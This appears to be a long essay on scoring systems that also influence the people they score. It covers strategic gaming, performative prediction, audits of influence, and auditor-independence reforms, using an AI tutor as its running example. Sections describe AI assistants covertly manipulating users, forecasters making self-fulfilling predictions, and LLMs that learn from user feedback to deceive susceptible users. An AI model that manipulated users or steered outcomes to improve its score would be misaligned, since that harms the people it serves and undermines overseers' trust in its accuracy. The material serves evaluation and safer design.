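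A scorer can use effects of an ability, not only its causes, and still encourage people to improve it. Exam answers don't cause knowledge, but exams encourage study when studying is the easiest way to produce the right answers. Miller and colleagues show this mathematically with a rule that relies only on an effect of ability but still leads people to raise that ability. Coaching matters so much because it can change which way of producing the right answers is easiest.

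An AI tutor that also marks the exam might know that a student loses marks because she confuses a sample with a population, and explain the difference. It might also know that its marking gives credit for any answer that mentions sample size, and tell her to mention it every time. Both raise her grade, and rewarding the tutor for higher grades favours whichever takes less effort. A tutor from another company has the same incentive but knows less about how the exam is marked.

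*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) complicates the causal account by pointing out that people often change something the scorer can't see, which then changes the feature it can see. A student's essay may become clearer because they understand the material better or because they used a template, so labeling clear writing as causal or non-causal can be meaningless. This is one argument for keeping assessment and intervention together, because the tutor watched the student work and may know where the clarity came from, while an outside examiner sees only the essay.

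Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on child-welfare tools that count a family's use of public services as a sign of risk. Families who know this may avoid food stamps or public housing they need.

### Pretending to be someone else

When a system uses what it has learned about people to decide how much help to give them, they may gain by appearing to need more. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that pays people to travel in less polluting ways. The regulator pays little or nothing to those who would cycle anyway and more to those who prefer to drive, so a keen cyclist could gain by pretending to prefer driving.

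Earlier models assumed that the regulator believed whatever profile a person reported, which made lying free. Araldo and colleagues instead have the regulator infer the profile from past choices, so the cyclist has to make the trips a driver would make. The advantage of pretending is the gain from better offers minus the cost of making choices she doesn't like. They proved that in round t the gain is at most

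R√((t − 1)I/2)

where R is the difference to her between the largest and smallest payments while she pretends, and I measures how easily one round of choices can tell the two profiles apart. If C is the least that pretending can cost her in a round, it can't pay while t is below 1 + (2/I)(C/R)². With C at half of R and I at 0.1, that rules out a profit in the first five rounds. If the profiles are harder to tell apart and I is 0.02, it rules one out in the first 25.

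A regulator that learns slowly is therefore harder to fool, but it also takes longer to offer honest people the right payment. The guarantee weakens over time, and once it runs out, people may or may not benefit from pretending. In simulations based on travel choices in London, with payments of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three types of traveller, people lost more by pretending than they gained. They did benefit overall when the regulator simply believed what they told it.

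The result assumes that the cyclist sticks to one false profile throughout. An adviser with information about how the regulator draws its inferences could suggest an easier pretence, such as driving only on wet days, when she would rather drive anyway. A similar problem could arise with the tutor if students deliberately give wrong answers in practice work to get easier exercises or more hints. If practice work counts towards the grade, the marks they would lose discourage this. A firewall that keeps practice work away from the scorer greatly weakens that deterrent, which is a drawback of separating the roles.

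### How real people respond

Most of these models assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, give three reasons to doubt this assumption. First, it predicts patterns that are often missing from real data. In the example with a threshold of 70, nobody should score between 45 and 70, and many students should score exactly 70. American credit scores from 2003 show no gap or jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loans, and restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up. New York's school exams did have jumps at the cut-offs, but teachers had caused them by adjusting marks.

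The second criticism is that the model's stable points are fragile. If everyone games, a threshold of 95 is stable, because nobody who deserves to pass is left below it. But if a few students never game, some of those who score between 70 and 95 will clearly deserve to pass, and a scorer that retrains on these results will lower the threshold. When it falls to 70, the gamers return, and retraining raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in general no stable rule exists if any fixed share of people, chosen at random, doesn't respond.

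Jagadeesan and colleagues' third criticism matters most to the people scored. Among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming that people game the rule perfectly leads the scorer to choose the rule with the highest social burden. A school that assumes every student is an expert at gaming will therefore set its threshold too high. They propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This removes the jumps, restores stable points and leads to less extreme thresholds.

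Experiments also show that people make mistakes even when they can see the whole scoring rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application. A chart showed how much weight an AI gave each part. With two equally weighted parts, 21 of 27 people found a best answer, compared with 5 of 24 for two unequal parts and 1 of 24 for four unequal parts. Most spent too little time on the most important part, and in the hardest version 18 people spent time on a LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted.

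Such mistakes don't always help the scorer. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the scorer can lose accuracy if the people who fall short of the threshold are mostly qualified. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical approach to people who may not fully understand the rule or what causes what.

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones, as lending apps there do. In some weeks the app offered them real money, up to 1,000 shillings, if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Its rule for guessing rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who didn't know this made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts on average,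 the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who saw the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These averages are too noisy to prove much individually, but responses to simpler offers, such as a payment for each text sent, were much clearer. Gaming was 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile of skill as for those at the 10th.

None of these experiments gave people an AI adviser. Dividing ten hours between four parts of an application is a simple calculation, and a chatbot that had the chart could do it for everyone. I therefore expect advisers to make people behave more like the perfect gamers in the theory, so evidence about unaided people probably understates how much gaming a combined system will face.

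### Whether secrecy can replace separation

A company might argue that it doesn't need to separate the roles if it keeps the scoring rule secret, since people can't game a rule they don't know. The Kenyan results give this some support. Across all the characteristics that Björkegren and colleagues tried to predict, a standard rule had an average error of $4.00 when hidden and $4.93, or 23% more, when shown.

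Björkegren and colleagues also tested a rule designed to withstand gaming. They estimated how hard each behaviour was to fake and put less weight on the easy ones, such as outgoing texts. When everyone could see this rule, its error was $4.31, only 8% higher than that of the standard rule when hidden, so it provided much of the benefit of secrecy without being secret. This is useful where rules can't be kept secret. They note that European data-protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

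Scoring rules can also be hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected credit records from volunteers to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

Partly leaking a scoring rule can cause more errors than publishing it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the scorer's error when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. Suppose the school secretly sets the threshold at 95 to allow for gaming, and students guess 93. Because of this two-mark mistake, nearly everyone the higher threshold was meant to let through fails. Those who deserve between 70 and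 93 game their way only to 93, and those who deserve 94 see no need to game.

Keeping the rule secret can also reduce scoring errors. If the secret threshold is 70 and students guess 68, those who game the score all stop at 68 and fail, while everyone who deserves to pass does. But the school can't count on this, because when it hides the rule, it can no longer predict how students will respond. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could greatly increase errors and could do the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

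A more basic problem with keeping the scoring rule secret is that a system that also gives advice may already have access to it. Even if developers forbid an AI tutor to reveal the rule, its feedback can give it away. Suppose a student can submit practice work of any standard and learn only whether it passed. By halving the range each time, she could locate a pass mark between 0 and 100 to within one mark in seven attempts. She could also test whether the marker rewards a particular phrase by adding it to an answer and seeing whether the mark changes.

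Secrecy therefore can't replace separation, because the rule stays secret only if the adviser can't see it and students can't practise freely against the real marker. If a school publishes its rule, any adviser can read it and help students game it, even when the adviser is separate from the marker. The school then still needs a rule that makes studying the easiest way to pass.

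## Testing whether the system gains by changing people

Developers may train a scorer, or choose between versions of it, in a way that rewards changing students instead of assessing them accurately, even though the scorer has no motive like a student's desire for a better grade. An evaluator can test for this by asking whether the system can influence people, whether its objective improves when they change, and whether its training can pick up that improvement. It makes sense to start with the first question, because a system that can't influence people has nothing to gain from trying to steer them, however badly its developers chose the objective.

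### Whether the system can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for regulators who need to know how much influence a digital platform has over its users. They define performative power as

P = sup_f (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current data about person u, f is a change the firm could make, and z_f(u) is what the data would be after that change. The formula averages the distance between the two over all n people, and "sup" means taking the change with the largest effect. For the tutor, z could be a student's mark in June, dist the number of marks gained or lost, and f a switch to easier exercises or more hints.

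The distance counts movement in either direction. Suppose a new way of choosing exercises raises half the students' marks by 6 and lowers the other half's by 6. The class average stays the same, but the tutor's performative power is at least 6 marks. To detect this, an evaluator should compare students with others of similar ability.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a system with low power can gain little by steering people. Suppose a developer fits a new model to data collected under an earlier one and ignores the new model's own influence. Once the new model is in use, its loss is at most 4LP above the lowest that any available model could achieve, where P is the power and L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For squared error on a pass-or-fail result, L is 1. If no change to the tutor could alter more than 1% of results, steering could therefore lower the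 loss by at most 0.04.

The bound is loose for a powerful system. In the stronger class, whose stable forecast was 0.6, the bound allows a gain of 1.2, although the loss can never exceed 1 and the real gain was 0.04. It also holds only if z includes everything that affects the loss. A small effect on final marks is therefore not enough if the tutor can also change the practice answers it uses to predict those marks.

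People's alternatives limit performative power. In the earlier gaming example, a pass was worth 1 to a student and each extra mark took effort worth 0.04, so she would add up to 25 marks to pass. If she could get another qualification worth 0.6 without gaming, passing this one would gain her only 0.4, so she would add at most 10 marks. Hardt and colleagues also found that a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and that in a simple market two firms offering identical services have none. A school's AI tutor tailors everything to the student, who usually can't choose another. In Hardt and colleagues' analysis, firms that act together also combine their power, so a company's tutor and marker should be assessed together as well as separately.

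### The search-ranking experiment

The effect of any one change an experimenter tests gives a lower limit on performative power, since the firm may have a more effective change available. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this fact to measure Google's influence over web traffic without Google's help. They started from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results.

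The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Each time one of them searched, the extension hid the results for about 40 milliseconds and then showed them either unchanged or rearranged, choosing at random. It kept the same arrangement if the person reloaded the page or repeated the search. It recorded the position of each click but not the search query. Over five months it collected about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

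The top ordinary result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. Whichever result came first got the most clicks in every arrangement, so Google's own data would have appeared to support any of these rankings. Google's ranking did contain real information, because its usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there. But the only way to learn how much of that result's success came from its position was to move it.

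Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then worked through a hypothetical case to show how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. They supposed that 80% of referrals to a rival price-comparison site come from Google, and that 70% of these arrive while the site is one of the top two results. In the experiment, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it dropped one place and adverts and a Shopping box appeared as well. They assumed a loss one-fifth smaller for the second result and, to be cautious, used the smaller figure for both positions. The share of the site's traffic that Google could redirect is then

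0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. The 80% is close to a figure of up to 82% in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is only a supposition. The 66% comes from the 3.2% of events in which Google would normally have shown a Shopping box. These are the right searches for a dispute about shopping, but the figure includes the effect of adverts, which weren't what the Commission objected to. Without the adverts the loss was 53%, which lowers the estimate to about 24%. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally, not a random sample of Google's users.

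The multiplication is also useful outside search. A system's power depends on how strongly it affects the people it reaches and how much of the outcome passes through it. If a tutor changes its users' marks by 5 on average, and 40% of a year group use it, its power over the whole year group is 2 marks.

### How far conversation moves people

An AI tutor influences people mostly by talking to them, and recent trials show that a single conversation can have a large effect. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical purchases or personal conflicts with an AI assistant. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants got a neutral assistant, and others got one that was secretly trying to promote a harmful option. In the personal scenarios, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a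 harmful option with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the manipulative one. The difference was also large for purchases, although the paper reports the figures as 35.8% and 62.3% in its abstract and 28.3% and 61.4% in its results.

Asking users what they thought of the assistant would not have exposed the manipulation. In the personal scenarios, 86.4% of users of the manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. Giving the assistant established psychological tactics made little difference to how often people chose badly, so the hidden aim was enough without them.

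*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of studies, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The tasks covered public policy, investments and food supplements. One group read cards that argued for one side, a second talked to a model with a covert goal, and a third talked to a model that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the investment task, both versions of the model changed more people's minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake bonus money. In the food supplement task, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

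Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in the policy conversations. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model without such instructions, yet the two models were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a tutor's influence by counting suspicious phrases in transcripts. The results also differed between countries and subjects, so a trial of financial advice in Britain is weak evidence about teaching in India.

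Telling people about the persuasion may not protect them. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed such products first. When the chatbot promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and people were warned beforehand. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, 40.7% did, perhaps because hiding it meant arguing less forcefully. Other experiments looked at real actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counted signatures on real petitions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, partly by measuring donations to charity.

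Two trials from November 2026 found much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants acted as advisers, and the rest decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Neither a chat with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed what they did with the money. The model's role was to advise, whereas in most of the experiments above it had a side to argue.

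The other trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly gave some of them a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation in a separate survey experiment moved them by 0.36. The covert chatbot could rarely argue against people's views because they seldom talked about anything related to basic income.

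As in the search estimate, the total effect is the effect per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. Here the effect per conversation is strong, but there are very few conversations. This offers little reassurance about a tutor, which talks to students all year about the subject it will mark. To measure a tutor's power, a school would have to vary what the tutor does, such as its hints or its choice of topics, for randomly chosen students and follow them until an outside examiner has marked their work.

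### Whether the objective rewards moving people

A system may be able to move people without scoring any better for it. Developers often assume that a good measure of accuracy rules out the problem, because it rewards honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one. If a student's chance of passing is q whatever the tutor says, then a forecast of p has an average loss of

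q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part reflects how unpredictable the result is, and the tutor can't change it. The second part is a penalty for reporting anything other than q, so the tutor does best by reporting honestly.

Now suppose that the forecast affects the student, whose chance of passing becomes f(p). The average loss is then

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

and the tutor can also lower the first part, by pushing her chance towards 0 or 1. An honest forecast is one that comes true once the tutor announces it, so that p = f(p). If the tutor exaggerates slightly from there, the penalty grows only with the square of the error and is tiny at first. The benefit of a more certain result grows in proportion to the exaggeration. A small exaggeration in the right direction therefore pays, except when the chance is exactly 0.5 or students don't respond to small changes in the forecast.

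Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error, there are cases in which exactly one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one scores better. They also showed that for smooth scoring rules, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

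Their example of a bank run shows how harmful the result can be. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. An honest forecast of 10% has a squared error of 0.09 on average. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, one follows 94.6% of the time and the average error falls to 0.054, the lowest available. An AI that minimised squared error would therefore announce a certain run and very probably cause it, although a truthful forecast would have left the bank with a 90% chance of escaping one.

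Oesterheld and colleagues also showed a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the real chance. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. If raising a forecast by 10 points never raises a student's chance by more than 2, the tutor's best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most 10 points. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

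With only two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum slope can choose a different scoring rule that makes the gap as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. A school could therefore find such a rule for forecasts of pass or fail, but may not be able to for forecasts of grades from A to E. Even when such a rule exists, it only makes the forecast honest, and in the bank example forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest.

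To apply this to a real system, an evaluator must first find every number used to decide which version to keep, including the training loss, any reward, and the figures managers use to choose what to release. The evaluator can then check whether each number improves when people respond to the system. For instance, a school could compute a new model's forecasts for two random groups of students and show the forecasts to only one group. If the model's average loss were 0.19 in that group and 0.22 in the other, and the gap were too large to be chance, then showing students the forecasts would be making the model look more accurate. There would then be an incentive to influence students, even if the developers didn't intend one.

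### Whether training can find the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that knows how people will respond and picks the best-scoring report. A model in training may never learn how people respond or which report scores best. For example, when people respond mildly, ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast, which is honest.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the first experimental method for checking whether training hides or reveals a system's incentive to influence people. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example,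 a news recommender has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A training method that does not account for how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's readers hides this incentive. A method that compares long-run results may reveal it, but the recommender might still not pursue it if it fails to learn which articles drive those readers away.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each model still learns in the ordinary way, but the method also selects the models that perform best.

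They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a model that could find the incentive would almost certainly pursue it. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the right prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now and reduces the error later. A model passes if it keeps predicting 0.

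The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the model plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A model that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the training to count only the current reward, so the model should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means the model gave up current reward to improve its future circumstances, which the training was supposed to prevent.

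Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training used the same loss and reward and changed only the training procedure, but it often failed both tests, especially with many models and short intervals between selections.

Selection over a longer period explains part of this, since a model's earlier sacrifices have brought their benefits by the time the method compares results. But population-based training failed even when it selected after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in a better position when the method compares results. To check this explanation, they tested Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with no selection among models and no weight on future reward. It failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Removing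 selection and long-term goals therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will pass the test.

The same thing could happen with tutors. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of a tutor in 20 schools, and each term it replaces the four whose forecasts were least accurate with copies of the four whose forecasts were most accurate. If one version happens to discourage weak students, so that they fail as predicted, the company will copy it for its accuracy, even if no version has learned anything about influence.

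Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which articles readers would click. Readers of several types clicked according to their interests. Seeing a topic at the top of the page increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. These effects changed the readership under either kind of training, but population-based training produced higher accuracy sooner. It also changed the mix of readers faster and shifted their interests more.

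When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, it changed them less. A weak system can therefore pass a test that a stronger one, trained in the same way, would fail. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, and developers can't apply it elsewhere.

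They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the models through different copies of the environment. If a model makes a sacrifice to improve its surroundings, the next model gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. For the tutors, this would mean judging each version in a school where another version had taught the term before. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation, so a remedy that succeeds in a toy problem needs to be tested again in more realistic settings.

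### Language models that learn from their users

Krueger and colleagues used tiny models and invented readers. Later work suggests that large language models can find the same kind of incentive without population-based training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to get approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that led to better ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

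A trial that measures only the average effect could easily miss harm concentrated in a few users. If a model made a harmful choice 50 percentage points more likely among 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the overall rate of that choice would rise by one point. Williams and colleagues also found that further safety training and using AI judges to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what behavior training can produce, but not how often it occurs in real products.

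Evidence from real use is less direct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop in which models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from them again. In its mathematical model, people treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own views. With one AI and 100 people, the group settles permanently on a false belief if each side counts the other's stated confidence at more than a tenth of its face value. The paper also reports that in real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. In other cases it rose, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models.

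*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also used real conversation logs, and found that after the release of GPT-4o the model suggested next steps more often and users went along with them more often. Both studies are observational, and much else may have changed when a new version came out. Their results are consistent with training that rewards influence, a feedback loop that nobody's objective favours, or a model that makes better suggestions.

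User feedback has another weakness as a measure of quality: using the product can change what users like. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It reports that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If a company trains its next model on ratings from such users, it can't assume that higher ratings mean better support.

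### What the results justify

If a trial shows that a system influenced people, the evaluator can conclude that its performative power is at least as large as the measured effect. This doesn't show that the system gains from influencing them, or that the influence was bad, since good teaching influences people too. A trial that finds no effect covers only the changes, people and period it tested, and it may have been too small to detect a real effect. In the shopping experiment, moving sponsored products from a search page to a chat raised their share of choices by 4.4 percentage points. That wasn't statistically significant, but a real rise of that size would matter to sellers. An evaluator could rely on the bound without testing further only with good evidence that every available change has a small effect.

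If the system does better on its objective when people change, it has an incentive to change them. The developers then can't cite its accuracy as proof that it understands people, but they also can't yet conclude that it steers them. If the system does no better, training on that objective doesn't reward influence, though the system can still cause harm by accident, as in the earlier bank loan example.

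Failing a training test shows that a system's training method can teach it to exploit such an incentive. To show that a deployed tutor is doing this, an evaluator would need to compare it with an equally accurate tutor trained without data on how its influence affected students. If the deployed tutor changes students more, and in ways that make them easier to predict, steering is the most likely explanation.

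Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A system may have an incentive to change people but never pursue it because training hides the incentive, the model isn't capable enough or training ended too soon, or just by luck. Only the first reason offers protection, and only while the training method stays the same. A developer has to rerun the test after moving to a stronger model, starting to train on user feedback, or starting to choose versions by their live results.

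## What auditing, exam grading and clinical practice show about separated roles

If a scorer gains by changing or pleasing the people it scores, the usual remedy outside AI is to take away one of its two jobs. Professions can do this by paying the scorer the same whatever the score, by withholding information such as the name on an exam paper, or by giving the scoring to different people or another organisation. Some of these changes have good before-and-after records, and one was a randomised experiment.

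### Auditors who check their own firm's work

An auditor judges whether a company's accounts are reliable. The company pays the auditor, and the big audit firms have long sold advice to their clients too. The international code of ethics for accountants describes five threats to an auditor's independence. Auditors may have money at stake, review work that their own firm did, have argued the client's case to others, be too friendly with the client, or feel intimidated by it.

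Reviewing one's own work is the threat closest to the tutor's position. Suppose a firm designs a client's method for valuing unsold stock and later audits the value of that stock. If the method is wrong, the auditors may not want to embarrass their colleagues by saying so. But even honest auditors may miss the mistake, because people trained in the same firm tend to make the same assumptions.

The United States Congress acted on this worry after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, the design of financial information systems and several other services. Auditors could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved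 it in advance.

Researchers disagree about whether selling advice had made audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of massaged profits at companies that bought relatively more advice from their auditors. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, looked instead at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no clear link with fees for information systems or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors actually made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. When the American audit regulator later restricted some tax services too, audits did not improve, according to Lennox (2016)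 in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?*

This evidence is inconclusive, partly because companies choose how much advice to buy, and a company in trouble may buy more of it. The Act also introduced inspections of audit firms, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the ban's effect. And clients still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. A decade later, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors like these.

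### Separate businesses inside one firm

Britain has tried to separate auditors from advisers without breaking up the firms that employ both. In 2019 its competition authority objected that most big audits came from firms that mainly did other work. The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, then agreed to run their audit practices as separate businesses under the same brand. *Operational Separation* (2024), from the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, contains the current rules.

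Each audit practice has a board with a majority of independent outsiders and publishes its own profit and loss account. At least 75% of the practice's revenue must come from audit work. The firm must not reward auditors for sales that go to other departments, and neither side may keep subsidising the other. These rules separate money and management more strictly than people. Staff can move between the two sides, and tax or valuation specialists from the advisory side can work on an audit if the audit practice pays a market price for them.

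Setting that price was difficult. When the Centre for Public Interest Audit (CPIA) interviewed the firms for its *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), they said they had spent the most time on pricing and on deciding which specialists belonged inside the audit practice. Before the reform, no rule had required them to set a formal price for specialists' help.

The firms completed the change in late 2024. The separation is still voluntary, because in January 2026 the government dropped a planned bill that would have let a new regulator enforce it and, if necessary, split the firms completely. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, describes all four firms as "materially compliant". The FRC fully assessed two of them and accepted formal statements from the other two.

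Audits at the four firms are better than they were five years ago. For the second year running, at least 89% of the audits the FRC inspected at each firm needed no more than limited improvements. At BDO, which is among the six largest audit firms but outside the four, the figure was 50%. But Forvis Mazars, also outside the four, has improved over the same five years, so separation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) attributed some of the gains to wider regulatory improvements.

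CPIA also concludes that it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from separation. Its favourable view of the reform rests largely on reports from the firms and their new outside directors, some of whom warned against overstating their own influence. Australia may go further. Jha (2026) reports in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* that the reforms under discussion there include splitting up the firms.

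### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies still paid for their own audits after the American and British reforms. Duflo and colleagues used pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions, recommends improvements and reports to both the factory and the state regulator.

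The audit rules already included strong safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

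The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of the factories at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited such factories themselves repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
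- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

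Under the new system, false readings of this kind were 80% less common. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. At factories under the new system, 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

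The factories responded to the more accurate scores by cutting pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, as one would expect if factories feared punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

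The size of this effect depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 0.5% or 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. They argue against the cap because other samples from the same factories were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

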